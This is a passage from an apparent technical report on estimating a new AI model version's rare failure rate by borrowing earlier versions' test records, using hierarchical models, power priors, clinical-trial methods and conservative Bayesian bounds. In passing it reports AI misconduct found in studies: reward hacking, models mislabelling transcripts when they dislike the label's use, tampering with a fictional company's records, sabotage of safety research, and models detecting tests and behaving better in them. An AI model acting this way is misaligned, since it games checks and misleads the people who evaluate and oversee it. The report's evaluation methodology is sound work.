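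For rare failures, the ceiling can be expressed as a number of failures. The variance of a log failure rate estimated from x failures is about 1/x, so each observed failure adds about one unit of precision. An old record is therefore worth at most about 1/τ² failures. If rates typically change by a factor of two, that is 2.1 failures, even if the old record contains thousands. The approximation is good only when τ is small. If rates typically change tenfold, the formula gives 0.2 failures, while a gamma distribution with the same spread gives about 0.5.

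Under a uniform prior, the old model's 100,000 clean runs fix its log failure rate only about as well as a single observed failure would, with a variance of 1.64. The ceiling therefore costs it little:

| Typical change between versions | τ | Ceiling, in failures | New model's 95% upper bound, per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 2.9 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.69 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Factor of 5 | 1.61 | 0.4 | 8.5 |
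| Factor of 10 | 2.30 | 0.2 | 12 |

Even with tenfold changes, the bound is far below the 100 in 100,000 that the new model's runs support alone. This should make an analyst suspicious of the hierarchical model. In it, the new rate is always some multiple of the old one, so a very low old rate implies a very low new one. If the old model had ten million clean runs and rates typically changed by a factor of two, the bound would be 4.5 in 10 million. The ceiling limits how precisely the old record determines the new rate in relative terms, but a longer clean record still lowers the whole range. The hierarchical model also can't be used to predict a new behavior, such as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking.

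### Estimating τ from real models

To estimate τ, an analyst needs one behavior measured the same way on several successive versions. Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to all four GPT models. The four rates of hateful content ranged from 11.4 to 39.0 per 100,000 replies with no clear trend, so a common mean is reasonable.

The standard deviation of the four log rates is 0.60, or a factor of 1.8, and little of it comes from sampling error. The ceiling is therefore about 2.8 failures. GPT-5.4's sample of roughly 700,000 replies contained about 270 hateful ones, but they count as only about three when used as evidence about the next model, which is equivalent to a discount weight of 0.01.

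But the estimate of τ is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 2.2. The typical change could be anywhere from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 9, and the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.2 to 8.6 failures. If the running example's failure varied between versions as hateful content does, the new model's upper bound would be between 3.2 and 11 in 100,000, depending on τ.

A second series comes from another developer's models. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach a correct answer to a science problem through guessing or search instead of a valid derivation. On the same 289 problems, with one fixed judge, the rates for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4% and 35.2%. Log odds are a better scale than log rates for behavior this common, and the two are almost identical for rare failures. On the log-odds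 scale, τ is 0.59, nearly the same as for hateful content, though the close match is partly luck because this interval is just as wide. The series also shows that extrapolating a trend is risky, since the rate fell through Opus 4.7 and then rose for Opus 4.8.

Some behaviors vary more across versions than others. For self-harm content, the four GPT rates differ by less than we would expect from sampling error alone, so the usual estimate of τ is zero, which, taken literally, would justify complete pooling. Averaging the variances over the eight usable categories and subtracting sampling error gives a τ of about 0.4 and a ceiling of about six failures.

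Combining behaviors is probably the most practical way to learn more about τ from a few versions, although the eight categories are partly correlated and so provide less information than eight independent experiments would. It also assumes that different behaviors vary by similar amounts across versions, and *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It divides the variation in seven models' test scores by source. On tests of understanding, 67% of the variation came from general differences between models. On reasoning tests, the largest share, 46%, came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. If failure rates behave like the reasoning scores, a τ estimated from one behavior may be a poor guide to the τ for another.

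Existing test results can't be used to estimate how much versions differ in how often they sabotage safety research, the behavior that matters most to Anthropic's risk reports. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports no such sabotage in tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. Finding none in all three is compatible with equal rates and with rates that differ a hundredfold but are too low to detect.

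### The prior on τ decides the result

τ describes differences between versions, so the number of versions limits how well anyone can estimate it. With three versions, the 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. With five it runs from 0.60 to 2.9 times, and since the ceiling depends on τ squared, its own interval still spans a factor of 23. This is the same limitation that keeps the power prior's weight from settling when there are only two datasets.

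A Bayesian analyst therefore needs a prior on τ, and with so few versions the estimate depends heavily on that prior. Gelman (2006) illustrated the problem in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, using the effects of coaching programs in different schools. With only three schools, a uniform prior on τ left a lot of probability on implausibly large values, and with only two groups it does not produce a valid posterior. Gelman recommended a prior that gently restrains large values, such as half of a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. Chen and colleagues likewise write that the scale of the prior on this standard deviation controls most of the borrowing.

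The four rates of hateful content show how much the choice of prior for τ matters. A half-normal prior is the positive half of a bell curve centered on zero, and a larger scale makes large values of τ more probable.

| Prior on τ | Posterior median of τ | Implied ceiling, in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.31 | 10.5 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.59 | 2.9 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
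| Uniform | 0.89 | 1.3 |

The ceiling varies eightfold across the four analysts, although they all have the same data. Judging how much versions differ is still better than choosing a0 directly. People can argue about whether a failure rate is likely to triple between versions, and past releases give at least some evidence, but almost nobody has an intuition for whether an old run is worth 0.1 or 0.01 of a new one.

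### Three priors for a new version

A meta-analytic-predictive prior is the distribution that a hierarchical model, fitted only to the old versions, predicts for a new version. Chen and colleagues point out that this lets the analyst fix the prior completely before any new data arrive, which is useful when a regulator has to approve the analysis. An AI developer could publish such a prior before testing a new model, so that it couldn't later adjust the prior to suit the results.

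For hateful content, treating τ as known to be 0.60 gives a 95% prediction interval for the next GPT model of 6 to 88 per 100,000 replies. Allowing for the uncertainty in τ widens the interval to between 3 and 200. An interval this wide is little help in deciding whether to release a model, but it fairly reflects what data from four versions can support.

The robust version mixes this prior with a vague one, in case the new model differs more than past versions did. Bayes' theorem then updates each component's share according to how well it predicted the new data. The table applies this to the running example, using two alternative vague components. The informative component is based on the old record and assumes that the rate typically changes by a factor of two. The vague component starts with a 10% share. It is either uniform over all rates from 0 to 1 or gives equal probability to every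 tenfold range between 1 in 10 million and 1.

| Prior | Upper bound, no new failures, per 100,000 | Posterior mean, 3 new failures, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Informative only | 4.1 | 14 |
| With 10% uniform | 4.1 | 39 |
| With 10% spread over tenfold ranges | 4.5 | 95 |

The uniform component gives almost no protection when the new record is clean. Under it, a model unrelated to its predecessor would fail half the time on average, so a short test of 3,000 clean runs cuts its share from 10% to about 0.004% and removes the doubt about the old record that the analyst meant to keep. In the conflict case, its share reaches only 21%, because 3 failures in 3,000 runs are also unlikely under it. The second component handles the conflict much better, raising the estimate almost to the observed rate of 100 per 100,000. A vague component therefore has to be vague about the order of magnitude of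 the failure rate. Even then, the bound after a clean test hardly moves, and whether 10% is a sensible share is a separate judgment about how often a new version is unrelated to its predecessor.

A commensurate prior, which resembles one step of a random walk, centers the new model's parameter on the old one's and estimates the precision, or how close the two are likely to be. Chen and colleagues use a prior that favors either a precision of about 200, which for a log failure rate means a typical change of 7%, or a precision roughly uniform between 0 and 3, which means a typical change of at least a factor of 1.8. The average τ of 0.4 from the GPT categories corresponds to a precision of about 6, which falls between the two. Chen and colleagues warn that these defaults need scrutiny for each problem, and they look like a poor fit for AI versions.

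Another drawback here is that their version for several old datasets assumes those datasets all share the same coefficients. It would completely pool GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 and let only GPT-5.4 differ, although the older three differ by more than threefold on hateful content.

### What spoils a series

An estimate of τ includes differences in how the models were measured as well as differences between the models themselves. Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the model. When Ren and colleagues had three models judge the same 300 solutions, the share flagged ranged from 26% to 46%. That factor of 1.8 equals the typical difference between GPT versions on hateful content. Their main panel also barred judges from grading their own work. Opus 4.7 was on the panel and Opus 4.8 was not, so the panel would have applied different rules to the two models. They therefore used a single outside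 judge for each series.

Smaller changes, such as a different token limit, also matter. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Claude models mislabel a transcript when they dislike what the label will be used for. Opus 4.8's rate was 50% with a limit of 10,000 tokens (the units of text a model produces) and 74% with a limit of 32,000, because the lower limit cut off some answers before the model gave a label.

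An apparent difference between versions can disappear or reverse when more data is collected. An early draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 was worse than Opus 4.6 at holding back unwanted advice, based on only four shared scenarios. On 30 matched scenarios, Opus 4.7 was better. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), a gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did not replicate in fresh runs, although a gap between two Sonnet models did.

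A useful safeguard is to test the same version twice and measure how much the results differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which results from the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. It adds that none of the drift studies it surveys states how small a change it could detect. Two tests under the same model name may also involve different versions, because the provider can update the model behind the name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 made about two months apart through the same programming interface and found that the balance of good and bad behavior had completely reversed, while ChatGPT-4o's stayed about the same.

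A more worrying distortion arises when models recognize tests. If each version recognizes more tests and behaves better in them, the measured failure rate will fall while the real one stays the same. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. AISI's simulated workplace was realistic enough that models could not reliably tell ordinary tasks run there from real ones, but when asked, they could still identify the alignment tests from the tasks themselves. Failure rates from real use largely avoid this problem, but they mix changes in the model with changes in its users.

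Selection affects which series exist. Lynch and colleagues found that Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 tampered with a fictional company's records in 2, 8, 3 and 1 of 20 runs each, respectively. With so few runs, much of that variation is chance. They developed the scenario largely by testing it on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and they warn that a low rate may only mean that they did not find the variant that would elicit tampering from a particular model. A scenario tuned to an old model will tend to make later models look better than they are. Developers may also begin tracking a behavior because one version showed it unusually often, and the next version's rate will then usually be lower, regardless of what the developer changes. That would inflate the estimate of τ, while publishing only the stable categories would lower it.

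### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Evaluators already use hierarchical models, mostly to combine results across tasks and benchmarks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute. In its first worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Each domain has its own success rate, and the hierarchical model treats the log odds of those rates as draws from a common normal distribution. The estimates are 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, with an overall figure midway between them. A simple average over all the questions would have been much closer to the reasoning score, because there were over five times as many reasoning questions.

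Replacing "domain" with "version" gives the common-mean model above, so the software could in principle estimate τ. Luettgau and colleagues list model families among the sources of variation that such an analysis could include. But the settings in their example would not suit rare failures. The overall log odds have a Normal(0, 1) prior, while a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has log odds of −11.5. The standard deviation between domains has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, the first row of the table of priors above, which treats it as nearly certain that domains differ very little. The coding and reasoning scores differ by 1.8 in log odds, and the example needed thousands of answers per domain to override that prior. A handful of clean records would not be enough.

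Later studies suggest the approach is useful when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On a test of AI agents, hierarchical estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to check whether ending an evaluation early changes its conclusions.

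The closest parallel to predicting a new version is a study of people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models helped 153 novices with five laboratory tasks. They then used partial pooling to predict the effect on a similar task that nobody had attempted. They estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the core tasks they had observed was almost as wide in relative terms, from 0.69 to 2.35. Five tasks provide little information about how far a sixth might differ, so the modest extra width probably depends partly on the prior for the variation between tasks.

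### CENTRY

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a more ambitious model in which risk changes continuously while a system is in use. It has a fast hidden state for the system's current interactions and three slow ones for the risks from its data, hardware and models. The program predicts the next interaction, measures the prediction error, infers which slow state might explain it, and updates itself. It can then restrict the component that seems responsible.

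Treating risk as a slowly changing hidden quantity is sensible, and it would handle changes within a deployment that a version-by-version model misses. But when a developer replaces the model, CENTRY still needs a starting prior for the new one, which it takes from a rating of each component. Someone has to decide how much of the predecessor's rating carries over, and that depends on τ.

Rare failures are also hard for a method that learns from surprises, because 100,000 clean runs contain few relevant surprises. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behavior alone may not show how much risk comes from each of the three sources, so the split depends partly on the chosen rating procedure.

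The CENTRY paper lists seven contributions, including formal guarantees under stated assumptions. It gives an illustrative example, but none of the contributions is a test on records from a real AI system. A convincing trial would run CENTRY on the logs of several successive models with known failures and compare its forecasts with the previous-rate baseline, which Williams and colleagues' simulation did not beat on average.

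## Choosing the weight: simulation studies from clinical trials

Medical statisticians have the most practical experience with discount weights, because patients are scarce and successive trials often share a treatment. A typical trial compares patients on a new drug with a control group, who receive a placebo or the standard treatment. If the control group in an earlier trial received the same thing, researchers can borrow its results and recruit fewer new controls. Statisticians have argued since the 1970s about when this is safe. They test their rules for borrowing on simulated trials, where they know how much the old and new patients differ.

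### Pocock's conditions

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions that past controls should meet before a trial combines them with its own:

1. They received the same precisely defined treatment as the new controls.
2. They took part in a recent trial with the same eligibility rules.
3. Both trials evaluated the treatment in the same way.
4. The two groups are similar in the characteristics that affect the outcome.
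5. The same organization ran both trials, with largely the same investigators.
6. Nothing else suggests that the two groups would have different results.

Gore (1981), in *Assessing Clinical Trials*, notes that responses can drift over time and that patients in trials tend to do better than patients treated elsewhere. Gore also reports that Pocock checked 19 pairs of consecutive trials that shared a treatment. In four pairs, survival on that treatment differed at the 2% significance level. If nothing had changed between trials, the chance of four or more such results would be about 1 in 2,000.

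An AI developer can easily meet the fifth condition, and can largely meet the third and fourth by rerunning the old model on the new model's tests. The first is harder to meet. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle et al., 2020) explains that medical studies borrow mainly from control patients because the experimental treatment is more likely to change between trials. A new AI model is more like a changed treatment than a repeated placebo, so AI risk estimates rely on a kind of borrowing that medicine mostly avoids.

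Hatswell and colleagues write that even in medicine, historical data only occasionally meet the six requirements exactly. They replace the requirements with questions about how the studies differ, and use the answers to choose a method. If the differences are irreconcilable, they discard the old data. They accept complete pooling only if the two sets of controls come from essentially the same study. Most cases fall in between, and the analyst then needs a rule for setting the weight.

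### Rules for setting the weight

One approach is to ask experts how many new observations the old record should count as, then divide that by the number of old observations to get the weight. The FDA says formally eliciting expert opinion may help in some cases, and suggests comparing the effective sample size of the prior with the planned size of the new trial. Suppose experts decide that the old AI model's record should count for no more than the new model's 3,000 runs. The weight is then 0.03, and the upper bound after two clean records is 50 in 100,000, half the bound without borrowing. This method is easy to explain, but the 3,000 reflects the testing budget and doesn't depend on how similar the models are.

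Test-then-pool starts with a significance test of whether the two records differ. The analyst discards the old data if the test finds a difference and pools everything otherwise, so the old data's weight is always 0 or 1. The choice of threshold can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the new model fails once in 3,000 runs and the old one never fails. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, gives a p-value of 2.9%. An analyst using a 5% threshold would discard the old record and estimate a failure rate of 67 in 100,000, while one using a 2% threshold would pool the records and estimate 1.9 in 100,000.

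Empirical Bayes sets the weight to the value at which the power prior would have given the new data the highest probability. This weight can be high even when the old and new results differ. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) describes a trial in 40 children that borrows data from 40 adults, 12 of whom (30%) responded to treatment. Empirical Bayes gives the adult data full weight if anywhere from 9 to 16 of the children respond (22.5% to 40%).

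Shen and colleagues list other rules that measure agreement with a p-value or the probability that two rates are practically equivalent. The FDA describes elastic priors, which convert a measure of agreement into a weight using a function the analyst chooses, and warns that this freedom can make any particular function hard to justify.

Chen and colleagues describe a rule that sets the weight without using the new outcomes. It sorts patients into groups by their characteristics at the start of the trial and gives more weight to groups where the old and new patients overlap more. This resembles reweighting old AI runs to match a new pattern of use. Neither method can correct for a change in the model itself.

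Shen and colleagues treat the weight, a0, as uncertain and tune its beta prior. The analyst sets the largest tolerable difference between old and new results, then considers two hypothetical datasets, one that matches the old data and one that differs by that maximum. The chosen prior minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior for a0 and a target distribution, which is Beta(10, 1) for the first dataset and Beta(1, 10) for the second. A second version instead minimizes the average squared error of the final estimate across the two datasets.

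The two versions can give opposite answers about whether to borrow. With 30 old and 30 new observations and a tolerable difference of one standard deviation, the divergence version gives a Beta(1, 0.4) prior, which has a mean of 0.71 and favors borrowing, while the squared-error version gives a prior concentrated near zero. The squared-error prior reduced the error by only 5% to 12% compared with a uniform prior, depending on the tolerable difference.

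Neither version would work well on the running example. If the tolerable difference is a tenfold increase, from 1 to 10 failures in 100,000, then 3,000 new runs would most likely produce no failures at either rate. The procedure requires a prior that borrows heavily when the rate is unchanged and very little when it has risen tenfold, but the prior can't do both when the data are the same.

### The weight that minimizes log-loss

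Reznik derived a formula for the weight in August 2026. It minimizes predictive log-loss, which penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The best weight is

a0 = d / (2·N0·D + d)

Here N0 is the number of old observations and d is the number of unknown parameters, which is 1 for a single failure rate. D is the per-observation Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model's outcome distribution from the old one's. If the models are identical, D is zero and the weight is 1. Otherwise, the old observations count as at most d/(2D) observations, however large N0 is.

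The formula balances the vaguer forecast that results from borrowing less against the risk that borrowing more concentrates the forecast around a rate that is wrong by D per observation. It assumes that the difference between models stays fixed and that neither failure rate is exactly zero. The general proof also requires the number of borrowed observations to be large but much smaller than the new dataset. In exact calculations with success rates between 20% and 50%, the formula's weight was within 2% to 11% of the best one.

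The analyst has to supply D, and in the running example that means guessing how much worse the new model is. Taking the old rate as 1 in 100,000, the formula gives these weights:

| Assumed new failure rate | Weight | Old runs counted | Upper bound, no new failures, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the old rate | 0.62 | 62,000 | 4.6 |
| 10 times | 0.07 | 6,900 | 30 |
| 100 times | 0.005 | 530 | 85 |

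Reznik argues that a rough guess of D is enough because the loss changes slowly near the best weight, so an estimate within a factor of ten keeps the loss within a fraction of a unit of the minimum. His formula supports this only when the weight is too low. A weight ten times too low adds 0.7 units to the loss, which roughly halves the probability that the forecast gives the new data, while a weight ten times too high adds 3.3 units and reduces that probability 28-fold. An analyst who is unsure of D should therefore choose a weight that is probably too low.

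In the conflict case, the new model failed 3 times in 3,000 runs. Putting that observed rate of 1 in 1,000 into Reznik's formula gives a weight of 0.005, which counts about 530 old runs, while empirical Bayes gives 0.01, or 1,000 runs. The difference comes from the initial prior. Reznik's exact results use the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), and empirical Bayes would also give 0.005 with that prior. The choice of weight hardly matters here, since the estimated failure rate is 113 in 100,000 with the lower weight and 100 in 100,000 with the higher one.

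When both records are clean, empirical Bayes gives the old one a weight of 1, because full borrowing makes a clean new record most probable. Test-then-pool also pools everything, but Reznik's formula can give almost any weight, depending on the assumed change.

### Why moderate conflict does the most damage

When old and new data agree, borrowing makes an estimate more precise and adds little bias. When they differ greatly, an adaptive rule detects the conflict and discards most of the old data. Moderate differences are large enough to bias the estimate but too small for the rule to detect reliably.

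Shen and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a numerical example in which the old data have a mean of 1.5, the standard deviation is 1, and the prior on the weight comes from their divergence method with a tolerable difference of 1.5. The table shows how far borrowing pulls the estimate away from the new data's mean. Without borrowing, the estimate's variance would be 0.033.

| Difference between old and new means | Pull toward the old mean | Posterior variance |
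|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.040 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.039 |

At a difference of 1, borrowing makes the estimate biased and less precise than one based on the new data alone. This bias then halves as the conflict between the old and new data becomes obvious.

A small difference between the old and new data can do harm if the weight on the old data is fixed too high. In one of Reznik's cases, 1,000 old observations have a success rate of 45% and 4,096 new ones have a rate of 50%. Complete pooling loses 4.8 units of log-loss, compared with 1.9 at the best weight and about 3.9 if the analyst ignores the old data. Berry Consultants' *The use of synthetic or external data in clinical trials* shows a similar problem with false positives. If outside data replace all of a trial's controls, the false-positive rate rises above 10% once the outside patients' rate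 is about 4 percentage points lower. If the trial keeps some real controls and counts each outside patient as half a patient, the difference can reach 8 or 9 points before this happens.

For rare failures, coverage is the more useful measure. The coverage of a 95% upper bound is the fraction of repeated tests in which the bound is at least as high as the true rate. In the running example, the old record is fixed at 100,000 clean runs, so only the number of failures in the 3,000 new runs varies between repetitions. The last three columns give the coverage when the new model's true failure rate, per 100,000 runs, takes each of three values.

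| Rule | Bound after a clean test, per 100,000 | True rate 1 | True rate 20 | True rate 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 100 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Test-then-pool, 5% threshold | 2.9 | 100% | 45% | 95% |
| Empirical Bayes | 2.9 | 100% | 45% | 80% |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 23 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Complete pooling | 2.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both adaptive rules do worst in the middle column. At that failure rate, the new model produces a clean record more often than not, and whenever it does, both rules give a bound of 2.9, about a seventh of the true rate. Coverage is even lower for smaller differences. At a true rate of 5 it is only 14%, but the bound is then more than half the true rate.

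The fixed weight looks safe at a true rate of 20 only because its bound after a clean test happens to be 23. At a true rate of 25, coverage would be 53%, and it falls further as the models diverge because the weight doesn't change when new failures appear.

Medical researchers running simulations have also found no rule that is safe in every setting. Hatswell and colleagues report that hierarchical methods seem to reduce bias the most, but that none of the usual methods is guaranteed to keep the false positive rate at 5%.

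### Borrowing cannot raise power for free

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a treatment that works. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues prove that, for most common trial designs, adaptive borrowing cannot raise power when the old data are relevant without also raising the false-positive rate when they are not.

Their trial in 40 children illustrates why. The treatment counts as a success if the children's response rate is convincingly above 20%. Among the adults, 30% responded. The table shows how many children must respond under each rule and the resulting error rates.

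| Rule | Responders needed | False-positive rate | Power if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Empirical Bayes | 11 | 16% | 69% |
| Test-then-pool, 20% threshold | 11 | 16% | 69% |

Borrowing raises the power, but a trial that used no adult data and required only 11 responders would have exactly the same power and false-positive rate as empirical Bayes. When Kopp-Schneider and colleagues tighten each rule to bring the false-positive rate back below 5%, the requirement returns to 13 responders and the gain in power disappears.

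The general proof works the same way. The old results are already known when the new trial starts, so any borrowing rule is in effect a list of new results that would count as success. For these designs, statisticians know which list gives the most power at a given false-positive rate, and it doesn't depend on the old data. An adaptive rule can match that list's power at the same false-positive rate but can't exceed it. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) adds that robust priors limit the damage when old and new data conflict but still involve trade-offs.

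The same limit applies to a decision about releasing an AI model. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance of approving a model that fails in 10 of every 100,000 runs. Such a model has a 74% chance of passing a 3,000-run test without a failure. Requiring zero failures is already the strictest rule that can approve any model, so no way of using the old record can bring the 74% down to 5%. The developer would need about 30,000 new runs.

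Kopp-Schneider and colleagues think trials should drop the demand for strict control of false positives rather than stop borrowing from old data. Their reason is that strict control means judging a rule by its worst case, even if that case is very unlikely. The alternative is to average the rule's performance over the plausible cases. If the old data are a good guide, borrowing will lead to fewer wrong decisions, so the important question becomes whether to trust them.

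This is a reasonable reply, but the average depends on how likely the bad cases are. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the new AI model's failure rate is still 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it has risen to 20 in 100,000. The average coverage of test-then-pool is 94.5%, close to the nominal 95%. If the two cases are equally likely, it falls to 73%. A good average also hides the fact that every error happens when the new model is worse.

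### The FDA's guidance and the amount borrowed

In draft guidance on Bayesian methods announced on January 12, 2026, which is not binding, the FDA accepts much of the case for averaging. Trials normally have to keep the one-sided false-positive rate at or below 2.5%, but the FDA says this default may not suit a trial that borrows. A sponsor could instead require a high posterior probability that the drug works, provided the prior accurately reflects the outside evidence, or could weigh the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

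In return, the FDA wants extensive justification for the prior. Sponsors should fix it in advance and show that they did not select only favorable studies. They should also simulate trials across a broad range of conflict between old and new data, including the case where the drug has no effect. The priors used to generate these trials are separate from the prior used in the analysis, and some of them should be pessimistic. The coverage table above is a small version of this exercise. An AI developer could publish such a table for its own rule before testing a new model, so readers could see how much worse the model would have to be before the rule failed.

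The FDA also explains why some discounting is often necessary. If a trial in children borrowed from successful adult trials at full weight, the adult data would often meet the criterion for success before any child had taken the drug. Complete pooling causes the same problem in the running example, where the new model's own runs barely change the bound.

Sponsors should report the prior's effective sample size across the whole range of plausible results. The scoping review *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* shows why a final estimate alone is not enough. It compares eight methods on two real trials, measuring borrowing after each trial as the posterior's effective sample size minus the number of new controls.

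The first trial tested a drug for a form of spinal arthritis. It had only 6 control patients of its own and could borrow data from 513 in eight earlier studies. All eight methods gave broadly similar estimates of the drug's effect, but the amount they borrowed ranged from 27 to 269 patients. The second trial, for Alzheimer's, had 55 control patients and five earlier studies to borrow from. There, the amount borrowed ranged from 9 to 259 patients.

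The review recommends reporting the total borrowed and, where the method allows, each source's contribution. Some common methods can't provide these contributions, and even when they are available, they may be uninformative. In the arthritis trial, one method estimated a separate power-prior weight for each of the eight earlier studies, but six new controls were too few to move any of the weights far from 0.5, where the prior had centered them.

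The effect estimates agreed partly because the drug worked so well that the controls hardly mattered. Of the treated patients, 61% responded, compared with about 25% of past controls. But a tenfold disagreement about how many old runs to borrow can change a bound on a rare failure rate almost tenfold.

### Rare failures and a single predecessor

Much of the medical case for adaptive rules depends on outcomes being common. In a trial where a quarter of patients respond, a few dozen patients can reveal a large conflict, so the middle range where adaptive rules do worst is narrow. In the running example, that range is very wide. If the new model fails ten times as often as the old one, 3,000 runs have only a 26% chance of showing even one failure. At thirty times the old rate, the chance is still only 59%. Most increases that would worry a developer therefore fall in the middle range. Gore's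 warning about trials, that "failure to establish bias is not proof that there is no bias," also applies here.

The scoping review's examples also had eight and five earlier studies, which showed how much results vary. An analyst with only one old model has to supply an estimate of that variation, just as they have to supply D in Reznik's formula.

Trials that borrow old controls also usually randomize some new ones. Both groups receive the same treatment, so any difference between them is a warning about the borrowed data. For a new AI model, the only equivalent check is its own runs. Rerunning the old model on today's tests is still worth doing because it shows whether the tests or the detector have changed, but it doesn't measure the new model.

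## Worst-case bounds for changed software and self-driving vehicles

Power priors and hierarchical models need a complete prior distribution, and that prior largely determines the answer when the records contain no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few beliefs from the assessor, such as being 80% sure that a failure rate is below some target. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest posterior confidence in the safety claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Researchers later applied it to self-driving cars, which, like AI models, rely on machine learning, change often and need very low failure rates.

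### How the worst prior places its mass

Suppose an assessor is 80% sure, before any testing, that the new AI model fails at most once in 100,000 runs. The assessor wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000 runs. The assessor then observes 3,000 runs without a failure.

The worst prior puts all its probability on two failure rates:

- The 80% has to lie somewhere between zero and 1 in 100,000. Clean runs are strongest evidence for the lowest rates, so the least favorable place is the top of the range, at exactly 1 in 100,000.
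- The other 20% has to lie above 1 in 100,000. The least favorable place is just above 1 in 10,000. Any lower and the claim would be true. Any higher and the clean runs would count more heavily against it.

The 3,000 clean runs have a probability of 97% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one. The posterior confidence is therefore 0.8 × 0.97 / (0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.74), or 84%. In general, if the assessor has prior confidence c that the rate is at most ε, the confidence that it is at most p after n clean runs is at least

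c(1 − ε)^n / [c(1 − ε)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n]

A worst-case prior may allow a failure rate only two values, which nobody believes is realistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the assessor's actual beliefs are the constraints, and that the worst prior is only the most pessimistic one consistent with them. They also point out that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, so a different claim about the same system has a different worst prior.

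The results can be less cautious than those of other methods. In the example, the 95% upper bound on the new model's failure rate is 53 in 100,000, about half the 100 in 100,000 that a uniform prior gives, because the 80% belief adds information. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many miles without a fatality would show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is as safe as human drivers, who have about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The classical method requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is initially 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. No amount of driving without a fatality can support a claim stricter than the hundredfold target, because the assessor has stated no belief about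 lower rates.

Failures change the result abruptly. In the conflict case, where the new model fails 3 times in 3,000 runs, the worst prior moves the 80% to a rate of exactly zero. A model with that rate could not have failed three times, so the confidence drops to zero. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no car can have a fatality rate below 1 in 10^15 miles, since tires and engines sometimes fail. That limit has little effect on the answer when there have been no fatalities, but largely determines it after one. For a bound of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles, the assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

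### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examine what an old system's record proves about a replacement that people think is better. They show that using the distribution of the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be better. An analyst might think this choice is cautious because it gives the new system no credit for the improvement.

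Suppose there is a 50% chance that the old model never fails and a 50% chance that it fails once in 1,000 runs. The new model never fails if the old one never does, and otherwise fails once in 2,000 runs, so it is no worse. After 3,000 clean runs of the new model, the chance that its next run fails is 9.1 in 100,000. An analyst who applied the old model's distribution to the same runs would get 4.7 in 100,000. The improvement halves the failure rate in the bad case, but it also makes 3,000 clean runs much weaker evidence against that case.

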